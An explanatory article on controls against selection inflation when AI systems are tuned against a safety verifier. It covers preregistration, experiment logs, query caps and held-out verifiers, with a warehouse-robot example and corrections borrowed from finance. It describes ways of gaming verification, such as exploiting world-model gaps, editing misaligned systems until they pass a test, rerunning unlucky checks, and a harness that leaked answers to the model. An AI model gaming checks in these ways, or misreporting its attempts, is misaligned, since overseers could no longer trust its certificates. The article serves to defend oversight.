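# Preregistration, experiment logs, query limits and held-out verifiers as controls on tuning AI systems against a verifier

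## What is verifier-guided development, and where does the developer's own selection come in?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposed methods that would require a mathematical guarantee about an AI system's behaviour before anyone relies on the system. A program called a verifier checks the system against a formal definition of acceptable behaviour, using a model of the environment where the system will act. In verifier-guided development, developers also use the verifier while building the system. They submit a version, use the verifier's output to change the next one, and repeat. Each submitted version, with its prompts, random seed and settings, is called a candidate.

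Verifiers make mistakes. A developer who submits many candidates and keeps the best-scoring one will tend to keep one whose score is partly due to those mistakes. Selection inflation is the part of the winning score that comes from these mistakes.

### What a certificate claims

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the framework by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in terms that the world model can express. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof covering every input. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing time grows is weaker still.

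In all these forms the guarantee holds, in the paper's words, "with respect to the world model". A certificate is therefore a claim about a system inside a model, and whether it applies to the real world depends on how good the model is. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0 (no model) through black-box simulators and causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models with a formal link to the laws of physics. They expect that engineers can write adequate models by hand for some controlled settings, but that in very complex ones a machine will have to learn the model from data or generate it some other way.

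The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs the largest public programme in the area, set out in 2024 to build consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a verifying "gatekeeper", but it has since changed course. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before and moves £18 million into tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. As proof search scales up, she expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

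Suppose a team is building a controller for a robot that carries shelves through a warehouse where people also walk. A language model writes the controller's code from a prompt, and a training run adjusts the controller's numerical settings. The team's world model covers the aisles, the floor's grip, the robot's brakes and how workers move. The specification sets a maximum probability that the robot hits someone during a shift, and the verifier returns an upper bound on that probability for any controller it receives. The team tries 100 configurations and reports the one with the lowest bound.

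Suppose the world model overstates the floor's grip near the loading dock, where rain blows in. In the model, controllers that brake late at the dock look no more dangerous than cautious ones, and they may even get a lower risk because they clear the aisle sooner. The lowest of the 100 bounds could easily belong to a controller that brakes late, and the robot would skid even though the team had calculated the bound correctly.

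### A valid proof about the wrong world

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of a valid proof resting on a faulty model, although nobody had selected the model for its faults. The system plays puzzle games without being given the rules, writes down the rules it infers, and proves theorems about them in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step. The researchers altered two game levels so that no player could win within the budget. Winning took at least 19 units in one level and 36 in the other, and the budgets were 18 and 35. In six runs the system produced six proofs that winning was impossible, and Lean accepted all six.

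The runs also produced six figures for the minimum cost of winning. Four were right, after the researchers allowed for a difference in how some runs counted the cost of the final move. The other two were 20 where the true minimum was 19, and 47 where it was 36, because the learned rules left out moves that the cheapest winning routes use. The verdict of impossibility happened to be true every time. But if the budget on the first level had been 19, the run with a minimum of 20 could have ruled out a win that the game allows, and Lean would not have detected the error. The researchers told the system only that the game allowed a cheaper win, and within four more attempts it had revised its rules and proved correct minimums.

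In a robotics case closer to the warehouse, Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, studied safety filters, which override a robot's action when a learned world model predicts danger. They trained a world model for a simulated car on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The existing filters they compared let the car collide. One of those filters treats disagreement among several predictors as a warning, but the disagreement stayed low across the whole space despite the mismatch, so a developer watching it would have seen nothing wrong. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares predictions with what the robot then observes, and it steered the car away in time. That helps once a robot is running, but a verifier that works only from the model, before deployment, has no such observations.

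These errors are systematic, so drawing more test cases from the same world model would not remove them. Selection makes them matter more. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

If a sound verifier proves that candidate 73 meets the specification in the world model, the proof holds however many other candidates failed. Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly leave open how the developer produced the system. However, the number of candidates the developer tried can affect how far anyone should trust the world model for the one selected.

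Selection can undermine their method of allowing for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the system should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, that bound is about 90 percent. It holds under any amount of selection if ε is a true upper limit for every controller the team might submit. But a team that estimates ε from records of ordinary driving only has an error rate for the situations that ordinary controllers reach. If the selected controller spends its time in situations where the rate is 0.001, the bound drops to about 37 percent, even though the proof is unchanged.

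*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) builds the same concern into a test of whether to trust a world model for planning. The test compares the predicted gain from a new plan with two sources of doubt: the model's error on its training data, and the distance between the plan and the behaviour those data cover. A plan can fail the test because it is too far from that behaviour, even if the model is accurate on the training data.

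Dalrymple and colleagues discuss optimisation pressure, but they mean the AI system's own optimisation. They warn that a stand-in measure for harm may track harm well in normal situations and stop tracking it once it becomes a target. Partly for this reason, they want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that optimisation can stop once the specification is met. A team that has 40 passing controllers and picks the one with the lowest bound reintroduces optimisation pressure through its own selection.

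### Two searches

Some of the search for a good candidate happens inside the algorithm. A training program may generate controllers, send them to the verifier and use each failure to shape the next attempt. Ammann describes infrastructure for this, with a fast loop of proposing and checking that stores counterexamples and feeds them into the next round. An auditor can estimate the size of this search by reading the code, which sets how many candidates each round produces and when the loop stops. A statistician can then correct for the size of the search, and a regulator could limit it.

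The developer runs the other search by hand. They look at the bound from last night's run, reword the prompt, change the seed or the learning rate, decide to stop training earlier, and start again. The code does not count these attempts. Suppose the warehouse team's program allows 1,000 calls to the verifier per run. After 100 runs the team may have made 100,000 calls, but the record of the winning run shows 1,000, which is within the limit. If the team moves the hand search into a tuning script, the attempts within the script can be counted, but the count misses the times the team edits the script and runs it again.

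Machine learning developers commonly choose a model and report its score using the same data, and much of this practice is public. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) collects examples. The official training example for PyTorch, a widely used software library, scores the model on the evaluation data after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version, which amounts to choosing the stopping point by the score. The developers of BERT, an influential language model, ran several random restarts on the smaller tasks and kept the best. Fregonara and colleagues found that such tuning inflated scores on all five benchmarks they tried, though often by little, and they favour reporting it openly over treating it as fraud.

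Random seeds are the clearest example of how selection can defeat a limit built into an algorithm. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and changing it does not improve the method. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model reveals about any one person's data. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates a dishonest researcher in this field who draws 10 runs from a pool of 500, ranks them and reports the top three. The privacy limit applies to a randomised procedure, and the paper insists that the seed be chosen truly at random. A researcher who picks a seed for its result is running a different procedure from the one the mathematics covers, even though the code is identical. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) counts every seed someone evaluates as another query to the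 data kept back for testing.

Prompts give developers far more options to choose from. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, catalogued the decisions open to researchers who run behavioural experiments on language models, among them the model, the wording, the randomness settings, the retry rules and the treatment of malformed answers. Trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and the abandoned ones usually leave no trace in the published work. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Behavioural research involves no verifier, but the warehouse team has most of the same choices and can try them as quickly and cheaply. Vaccaro also points out that a researcher who tested fifteen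 prompts before settling on one has not necessarily done anything wrong, but readers need to know about the fifteen to weigh the result. The same applies to the warehouse team.

### Four controls

Each of the following controls bears on the developer's search in a different way.

- A preregistered evaluation plan is a time-stamped record, fixed before the results, of what the team will test, how, how often, and what will count as passing.
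- A tamper-evident log records experiments so that someone who does not trust its keeper can detect later changes or deletions.
- A query cap limits how many times, or in how much detail, the verifier answers the developer.
- A held-out verifier is one that the developer neither used nor saw during development. Another party keeps it and runs it on the finished candidate.

Recording selection does not limit it. If the warehouse team keeps a complete log, an auditor can see that the reported controller was the best of 100 and discount its bound, but the team was still free to make all 100 attempts, and the reported bound is still inflated. A cap of 20 queries limits what the team can learn from the verifier, even if nobody records the queries, provided the team has no second copy of the verifier to practise on. A preregistered plan can state a number of attempts, but it restrains the team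 only if someone compares the plan with what happened and refuses results that depart from it.

Three tools recur in these schemes. The first is the hash, a short value of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. The *hash function* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likens it to a fingerprint of the file. The value depends on the file's entire contents, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. The warehouse team could publish the hash of its evaluation plan in March and reveal the plan in June. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that the June document is the March one, but this wouldn't show whether the team had drafted other plans.

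A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature provides evidence of who signed, assurance that the data have not changed since, and a way to stop the signer from later denying having signed. A verifier service could sign a statement that a controller with a certain hash received a certain bound. The signature would show that the service issued the statement, but not that the bound is correct.

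A holdout set is data that developers keep out of training and tuning to estimate how the finished system performs on new cases. If a team tunes against its holdout, the holdout becomes tuning data and loses its value. A held-out verifier extends the idea from test cases to the verifier itself. Fresh test cases guard against lucky draws, but if they come from the same world model, they contain the same mistake about the wet floor. Wang and colleagues note more generally that a model used to evaluate a system is informative only if it is sufficiently independent of that system and covers the conditions in which the system will operate.

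Little published work tests any of these four controls on verifiers that use world models. Most of the evidence comes from machine-learning benchmarks, clinical trials and laboratory records. It is good evidence about how people behave when they can choose which results to report, but a poorer guide to how large the problem is for world-model verifiers. Much of the error in a benchmark score is sampling noise, which a larger test set would shrink, whereas running more simulated shifts does not correct a world model's wrong assumption about a warehouse floor.

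## How much can selection inflate a verifier's score?

In a simple model where the verifier's errors vary as much as the candidates' true safety, half of the winning score is error, on average. Each candidate has a true safety V, and the verifier returns a score S = V + X, where X is the verifier's error. V and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A higher V means a safer candidate, and the average candidate has V = 0. Because the errors average zero, the score of a candidate picked at random would be unbiased.

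### The best of N candidates

The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has an expected value, m(N), of about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best of N scores then has an expected value of √2 × m(N), or about 3.55 for 100 candidates.

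Suppose an auditor knows only that V and X add up to a score s. The two have the same distribution, so by symmetry each has an expected value of s/2. The developer chose the winner by its score alone, so the winner's expected error is also half its score. The winner's expected score is √2 × m(N), so its expected error is m(N)/√2, or about 1.09 for 10 candidates, 1.77 for 100 and 2.29 for 1,000.

If one point in the warehouse example represents a halving of the collision risk, the reported risk for the best of 100 controllers is about 3.4 times too low (2 to the power 1.77). If the team reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 per shift, the true risk is about 1 in 2,900.

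Picking the winner is still better than picking at random, because its true safety is also 1.77 points above average. The error matters when the team or a regulator treats the winning score as a measurement of risk and compares it with a limit.

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis, where an executive who picks the project with the highest estimated value will on average be disappointed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains more generally that an unbiased estimate stops being unbiased once someone selects the option that looks best.

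The size of the effect depends on how much the candidates differ in true safety. If true safety has standard deviation τ and the verifier's error has standard deviation σ, error makes up σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winning score. When σ and τ are equal, that share is 50 percent. Halving σ cuts it to 20 percent, and doubling σ raises it to 80 percent. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes the extreme case from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, in which all the options are equally good and the winner's whole lead is error. That lead is about 0.85 standard deviations for the best of three options and about two for the best of 30. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a faulty simulation in their original paper and still found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart.

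A developer in the last week of tuning is probably near the bad end of this range. Small changes to a controller that already works barely alter its true safety, but the scores stay as noisy as before if every evaluation draws new random test cases.

The inflation grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the warehouse team made 100,000 verifier calls and each scored an independent candidate, the expected error would be about 3.1 points, compared with 1.77 for 100 candidates.

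### When large errors are more common

This slow growth depends on large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting for ever higher scores raises the expected true value without limit if the true value has no upper bound, errors are independent of it, and the probability of an error falls faster than any exponential curve as the error grows.

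Mistakes in a world model may behave differently. Suppose one candidate in 100 exploits a gap in the model that adds 10 points to its score, and that these candidates are on average as safe as the others. If a batch contains any of them, one of them will almost certainly get the highest score. The chance that a batch contains at least one is about 10 percent for 10 candidates and 63 percent for 100.

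| Candidates tried | Winner's true safety, normal errors only | Winner's true safety, if 1 in 100 exploits the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.06 |

With the gap, trying 100 candidates instead of 10 gives a team a less safe system on average, although the winning score rises from about 2.9 to 7.9. At 1,000 candidates, the winner's expected true safety recovers a little, because the batch now contains about ten exploiting candidates and the team gets the best-scoring of those. If the errors followed a power law, so that wider searches kept finding much larger errors, it would eventually move back towards the average.

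The example understates the problem because it treats exploiting the gap as unrelated to safety. The world model overrates controllers that brake late at the loading dock, and braking late there is dangerous. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a mathematical case of this kind, in which candidates with a lower true value tend to have larger errors in their favour. Selecting for the highest score then drives the true value towards zero, its minimum.

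Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes "regressional" and "extremal" forms of the law. The normal model describes the regressional form, and standard statistics can largely correct it. In the extremal form, strong optimisation reaches cases unlike the typical ones. This form is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. A developer who has tried 20 candidates and seen nothing odd has little evidence about what the best of 2,000 would look like.

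### Sampling error and systematic error

The error X combines two kinds of mistake. The first, sampling error, comes from using a finite number of test cases. Suppose the verifier estimates collision risk by simulating 10,000 shifts per controller, and all 100 controllers have the same risk in the model, 1 in 1,000 per shift. Each controller should have about 10 collisions, but the luckiest will typically have about three, so its risk looks 70 percent lower than it is. With a million simulated shifts per controller, the luckiest would have about 920 instead of the expected 1,000, an understatement of 8 percent.

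An auditor can remove this kind of inflation by rerunning the winner on simulated shifts that were not used to select it. The luck that helped it win will not carry over, so the auditor should see about 10 collisions per 10,000 shifts.

The rerun does not remove systematic error, because the fresh shifts contain the same dry floor. A formal proof has no sampling error, so selection can exploit only mistakes in the world model or the specification, and repeating the proof will not expose them.

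An auditor can also estimate sampling error roughly from the number of test cases, but cannot estimate systematic error from the scores alone. A standard deviation of 1.41 could come from equal parts real difference and error, or from a perfect verifier scoring candidates that really differ that much. To tell these apart, someone has to compare the verifier's predictions with reality or with a different world model. The comparison should include high-scoring candidates because they are likely to have the largest errors in their favour.

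A held-out verifier with its own world model can provide such a comparison, unless it has the same mistake. A cap on attempts limits how far a developer can exploit either kind of error, but it doesn't correct the errors themselves.

### When extra attempts do no harm

If a verifier never overstates a candidate's safety, a team can select from as many candidates as it likes. In the model's terms, X is never positive, so a candidate's true safety is always at least as high as its score, and the best of 1,000 scores is as trustworthy as the score of a single candidate. However, such a verifier will reject some safe systems. The condition also has to hold for every candidate the team could submit. A world model that underestimates safety in ordinary driving but overestimates it in one corner of the loading dock does not meet this condition.

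A fixed pass mark can also make the number of attempts irrelevant. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals, have debated a simple case. Suppose that 10 percent of the systems a team might train are aligned, and that a test judges both aligned and misaligned systems correctly 90 percent of the time. Of 1,000 systems, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A system that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, regardless of how many the team tried before it.

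Now suppose the team throws away each system that fails and trains a new one from another randomly chosen idea, until one passes. The chance is still 50 percent, whether two failures came first or 200, because the earlier failures did not influence the system that passed.

The normal model gives a similar result. If the pass mark is 2 points and the team stops at the first candidate to reach it, that candidate has an expected error of 1.32 points. This error is substantial, but it is the same after 50 attempts as after five, and the team can calculate it before starting. If the team instead keeps the highest of N scores, the expected error rises with N.

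The result changes if the team edits a failing system until it passes. Suppose a small change would let any failing misaligned system pass while leaving it misaligned. Training against the test can then find those changes. Once all 1,000 systems pass, the chance that a passing system is aligned is back to 10 percent.

Most tuning falls between discarding and editing. Those who favour saving the test for the end accept that developers normally use earlier scores to decide what to try next and aim for the highest score instead of stopping at a pass mark. They argue that this kind of validation still causes far less overfitting (tuning to the quirks of a test) than training directly on the test.

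Their critics reply that discarding isn't always better. The odds that a passing system is aligned depend on how common aligned systems are as well as on how well the test separates the two kinds:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

In the example, the odds that a passing system is aligned are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even. Feedback from the test can make the test worse and still improve the outcome if it also leads the developer to better systems. Suppose feedback raises the share of aligned systems from 10 to 40 percent, but also raises the pass rate of misaligned systems from 10 to 40 percent. The odds become 2/3 × 2.25 = 1.5, a 60 percent chance that a passing system is aligned. If the share of aligned systems had risen only to 20 percent, that chance would have dropped to 36 percent.

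The critics are right about the arithmetic, and their point applies to verifier-guided development, where the developer is supposed to learn from failures. But someone who sees only that the final system passed needs a check that the developer did not tune against to tell whether the feedback produced the 60 percent outcome or the 36 percent one.

### Failures as evidence about the rest

The critics also doubt that attempts are independent. Ideas from the same people tend to succeed or fail together, so each failure is some evidence that the remaining ideas are poor. This matters whenever nobody knows the share of aligned systems in advance, as is usually the case.

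Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that 10 percent or 1 percent of the team's systems are aligned. With the same 90 percent test, a system that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned at the higher rate and an 8.3 percent chance at the lower one. If the team kept drawing systems until one passed and discloses nothing else, the auditor learns nothing from the pass about which rate is correct, because a pass would have come eventually at either rate. The chance that the system is aligned is then the average of the two figures, about 29 percent.

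A log showing 20 failures before the pass changes the estimate. A system fails the test 82 percent of the time at the higher rate and 89.2 percent at the lower one, so 20 straight failures are more than five times as likely at the lower rate. The auditor should now put about 76 percent on the lower rate, and the chance that the passing system is aligned falls to about 18 percent. If the log instead shows that the first system passed, the chance is about 34 percent. An auditor therefore needs to know about the failures even when discarding them did not inflate the result.

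### A correction from finance

Investment researchers have long dealt with the same problem, because they test trading strategies on past prices and a computer can easily try thousands of versions. They usually rank the versions by Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated that researchers with five years of data should try at most 45 independent versions. If they try more, at least one is almost sure to reach a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, even if every version is worthless.

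The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, corrects for the number of trials. The first step is to work out the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach by luck:

SR₀ = √W × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here W is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is a constant of about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The part in square brackets approximates m(N), the expected best of N draws, and runs slightly high. The second step converts the winner's lead over SR₀ into a probability:

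DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the winner's ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and g₃ and g₄ measure how lopsided and how heavy-tailed the winner's returns are. Researchers commonly require a DSR of at least 0.95. A longer record makes a given lead over the threshold ratio more convincing, and each additional trial raises that threshold.

*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes stock-trading strategies and software automatically records every evaluation. After 102 recorded trials, the best strategy had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.69. This was above the luck threshold, which had reached 1.21, but the strategy failed because its deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 0.86 was too low. Over the following four years, which the search had never used, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared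 with 0.60 for holding the stocks.

That is a success for the method, but in Gencay's repeat runs the correction also rejected strategies that later made money. Five further searches of 18 trials each all produced strategies that were profitable in the later years, with ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, and the correction rejected all five. A rejection means that the evidence is too weak to rule out luck, not that the strategy is bad. Gencay estimates that it would take about eleven years of unused data to confirm a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6.

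The correction would be similarly strict in the normal model. It treats the whole spread of scores as luck, so for 100 candidates the threshold is the expected winning score, about 3.55. Roughly half of all winners would score below it, even though winners are on average 1.77 points safer than a typical candidate.

Shrinking the winner's score towards the average gives a better estimate of its true value than subtracting the maximum expected from luck. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared nine ways of estimating the true value of the best of 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated strategies. Subtracting the expected maximum over-corrected when the true values followed a bell curve. The James–Stein estimator, which shrinks the winner's score more when noise can explain more of the spread in scores, did best across many settings, though less well when the true values fell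 into two clusters. In the normal model, it would roughly halve the winning score from 3.55 to the correct 1.77, while subtracting 2.51 for luck would leave only 1.04. To use it, an auditor needs every candidate's score and a good estimate of the noise.

None of these corrections detects systematic error. Gencay planted a cheating strategy that could see the next day's prices. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 and its DSR was 1.00. In the later years its Sharpe ratio rose to 51.5, because the leak was still there. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out a less extreme problem, that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple trials and still get a materially different Sharpe ratio from a different testing program. A warehouse controller that exploits the overstated grip would likewise pass a correction for 100 attempts if its score was far enough ahead.

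*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, still recommends the deflated Sharpe ratio for strategies chosen from many, but López de Prado is one of the ratio's inventors, so the recommendation is not independent. Gencay suggests similar corrections for AI systems that write code or propose scientific hypotheses, but has not tested them outside finance.

### What counts as an attempt

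The formula assumes a number of independent trials, but real attempts are rarely independent. If a team changes one setting of a controller by 1 percent, the new version will mostly share the old one's errors. Suppose 100 equally safe candidates have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.9. Selecting the best one then inflates its score by about 0.79 standard deviations, which is close to the inflation from selecting the best of three independent candidates.

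Analysts therefore estimate an effective number of trials, which can be far below the raw count. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 trials into nine independent clusters of similar strategies. The strategy's observed ratio of 0.09 fell short of even the resulting threshold of 0.11. With the same spread of results, the raw count would have put the threshold at about 0.25. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead derives the effective number from correlations among the settings tried.

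A developer who can choose the clustering method afterwards can control the size of the penalty. If the candidates are fixed in advance and their errors are normal and positively correlated, the raw number of candidates gives an upper limit on the inflation. An auditor could start from that limit and ask the developer to justify any lower estimate.

It also matters what the raw count includes. Runs are easy to count, but that count leaves out how many times each run called the verifier. Counting distinct candidates leaves out repeat submissions. If the verifier simulates random shifts, a team could submit the same controller ten times and report the best result, which gives one candidate ten chances at a lucky score. Repeats add nothing if the verifier is a deterministic proof checker, because it returns the same result each time.

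Counting queries accounts for repeated attempts but treats all answers as equally informative. A pass or fail gives the developer much less information than a bound to six decimal places and a recording of the simulated collision. The recording shows where the model detects danger, and after enough recordings the developer can work out where it does not. The amount of information received is a better measure in principle, and some mathematical limits on adaptive queries use it, but it is harder to calculate.

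A log should record each query, with the candidate's hash, the seed, the verifier's version and everything the verifier returned. An auditor can derive the other counts from these records, but can't reconstruct the queries from a count of runs. The log needs the scores because the correction for selection depends on their spread. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) corrected its trading results for 545 logged trials, but most of the entries recorded other kinds of measurement, so the study had to use a theoretical formula for the spread of Sharpe ratios. With only 139 days of test data, the threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year. Pav does not expect true values much above 2.5 per year, so practically no strategy could have passed. A count of 1,620 trials, about three times as many, would raise the threshold only to about 0.29 per day over the same period, which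 suggests that when errors are close to normal, a moderate miscount matters less than a short test.

Even a complete log covers only one team's attempts. *Backtesting*, a paper on adjusting reported Sharpe ratios for multiple tests, notes that the analyst has to assume how many tests came before, and cites a count of at least 316 factors that researchers had already tried as explanations of stock returns. It calls the industry's habit of halving every reported ratio a serious mistake. If ten robotics companies use the same verifier and exchange tips on what passes, each company's log will understate how many attempts contributed to its controller.

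## What does a preregistered evaluation plan fix, and how are such plans evaded?

A preregistered evaluation plan records how many candidates a team will compare and how it will choose among them, before any candidate is scored. An auditor needs both facts to correct the winning score for selection, and a team that supplies them only after seeing the results can adjust them to favor the winner.

### What the warehouse team would write down

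A plan for the warehouse robot needs at least the following entries. The figures are examples.

| Item | Entry in the plan | What the team could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier and world model | Version and hash of each, with 10,000 simulated shifts per candidate | Switch to the version that gives the lowest bound |
| Specification | Any contact between the robot and a person counts as a collision | Stop counting slow contacts |
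| Pass mark | A bound of at most 1 in 10,000 per shift | Set the mark just above the winning bound |
| Number of candidates | 100 submissions, including repeats | Submit 1,000 and mention 100 |
| Selection rule | The lowest bound wins | Choose by bound, speed or cost, whichever favours a preferred controller |
| Stopping rule | The search ends at submission 100 | Continue until a good score turns up |
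| Exclusions | No scenario leaves the test after the first submission | Drop the scenarios that the winner handles badly |
| Crashed runs | A crash uses up a submission, and the team may rerun it once with the same seed | Call a bad result a crash and draw again |
| Earlier tuning | The number of earlier submissions, and the versions they went to | Tune for months, then register 100 "new" candidates |

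Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on language models that has counterparts to many of these entries. Researchers using it specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the retry limits, the rules for discarding malformed answers and the test that will decide the result. They also disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand, which models they used in development and whether early results shaped the hypothesis, and they confirm that they have not started collecting data.

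A loose rule on crashed runs is easy to exploit. Suppose the verifier simulates random shifts, and the team reruns its final check once whenever the result is below average, blaming a simulator fault. On average, this raises the reported score by about 0.4 standard deviations of sampling error, even with a single candidate.

Fixing the number of candidates at 100 lets an auditor calculate the selection inflation before the team starts and set a stricter pass mark to allow for it. It does not reduce the inflation. In the normal model, the score of the best of 100 still overstates its safety by 1.77 points on average. The plan could also accept the first candidate that passes instead of the best of 100, so that the expected error no longer depends on how long the search takes.

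Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *AEGIX PULSE*, applied such a plan to a commercial system, still in development, that writes social-media posts. They fixed 96 test tasks, the evaluator, the scoring and the stopping rules, and limited how many changes they could make to the system. They excluded 44 tasks they had already used to diagnose problems. When the provider's rate limits or incomplete responses interrupted a run, they recorded each retry separately and kept the failed attempt.

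One of their four planned comparisons had a p-value of 0.03, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) Correcting for all four comparisons raised the p-value to 0.12, so they did not claim a confirmed effect. The plan constrained their wording less than their statistical test, and they still describe the result as encouraging, although the effect pointed slightly the other way in a smaller set of human reviews.

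### What stays open

The warehouse team can still choose prompts, seeds, training settings and controller designs in response to earlier scores, since the purpose of verifier-guided development is to learn from the verifier. The team cannot describe all 100 candidates in advance because the fortieth depends on the results of the first 39. Vaccaro's template allows this kind of staged work if researchers write the decision rules beforehand. For example, they might commit to giving the model more context if its accuracy in a pilot falls below 20 percent.

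The plan also doesn't ensure that the world model is accurate. If the registered model overstates the floor's grip at the loading dock, the team can follow the plan exactly and still certify a controller that skids there.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, describe a similar failure in tests of language models. A harness is everything around a model that affects its score, including the prompts, the retry rules and the code that reads its answers. An automated search found a harness change that raised a small model's score, and the gain held up on fresh questions. Audits later found that the gain came from questions on which the original harness had failed to read any answer, and that the program had been sending the model the correct answers along with the questions. Xu and Chen then planted defects in an evaluation, and repeating it through the same pipeline reproduced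 the distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could assess. A team that preregisters a faulty procedure can expect the same problem.

### How far an open choice can move a result

Vaccaro's 2,430 experiments on anchoring combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. She calculated an anchoring index for each combination, where zero means no effect and human studies typically find 0.3 to 0.6. Her results ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to more than 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show anchoring and present them as evidence that the effect is general.

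Some of that spread is real, because the nine models may behave differently. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration. It does not measure how often researchers pick favourable combinations, and she has not tested whether her template stops them from doing so.

The way a team defines success can matter as much as its settings. Jessica Hullman, in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, gives the example of predicting how often people will re-post a social-media message. A model can be right almost 100 percent of the time about whether a message will get at least ten re-posts, because very few do, but explain only about 35 percent of the variation in the number of re-posts. The warehouse team could similarly improve its bound by counting only collisions above walking speed.

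Hullman and four other researchers, led by Jake Hofman, proposed preregistration for predictive models in 2023. Researchers complete the first part of their two-part form before training, describing the prediction problem, the variables, how they will build and transform the data, the measures of success and the simpler methods they will compare against. They complete the second part after training and validation but before opening the test data, describing the chosen method and how they trained it. This division suits verifier-guided development. The warehouse team could complete the first part before its first query and the second after choosing a finalist but before anyone runs a held-out verifier on it.

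The researchers tried the form on six doctoral students in machine learning, who used survey answers to predict depression among teenagers. Several needed reminders to be specific about measures and data transformations. Even after the researchers had explained the purpose of preregistration and guided them through the form, three students said they would have responded to a disappointing test result with steps likely to spoil the estimate, such as retuning the model and testing it again. The trial was too small to show how well the form works, and it had no comparison group, but it suggests that filling in the form does not by itself change habits, and Hullman calls the scheme an honour system.

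### Proving when the team wrote the plan

The team can prove the date of its plan without publishing the contents. It sends only the plan's hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The team can also enter the hash in a public log. The plan should include a long random number. Otherwise, a competitor who can guess everything except the pass mark could hash the plan with each plausible mark until the hash matches.

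PRML is a file format for preregistering AI evaluations. According to its developer's funding page on Manifund, a fundraising site, the evaluator fills in nine fields before the run. Software then hashes the file, obtains an independent timestamp and can enter the hash in Rekor, a public log. Anyone can later check the record offline with a program that returns pass, fail or tampered.

A PRML record does not yet prove that the evaluator set the pass mark first, although its developer claims that it does. The developer acknowledges that a record does not prove a result correct. The timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain time, but PRML has no standard way to tie the file to evidence from the run. A team could evaluate its controller in May, choose a pass mark that the result meets, timestamp the plan in June and evaluate the same controller again in July. Its record would be valid,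 and only a log of its runs could reveal the May result. The developer calls the missing link between file and run the main technical gap and is seeking $13,000 to build it.

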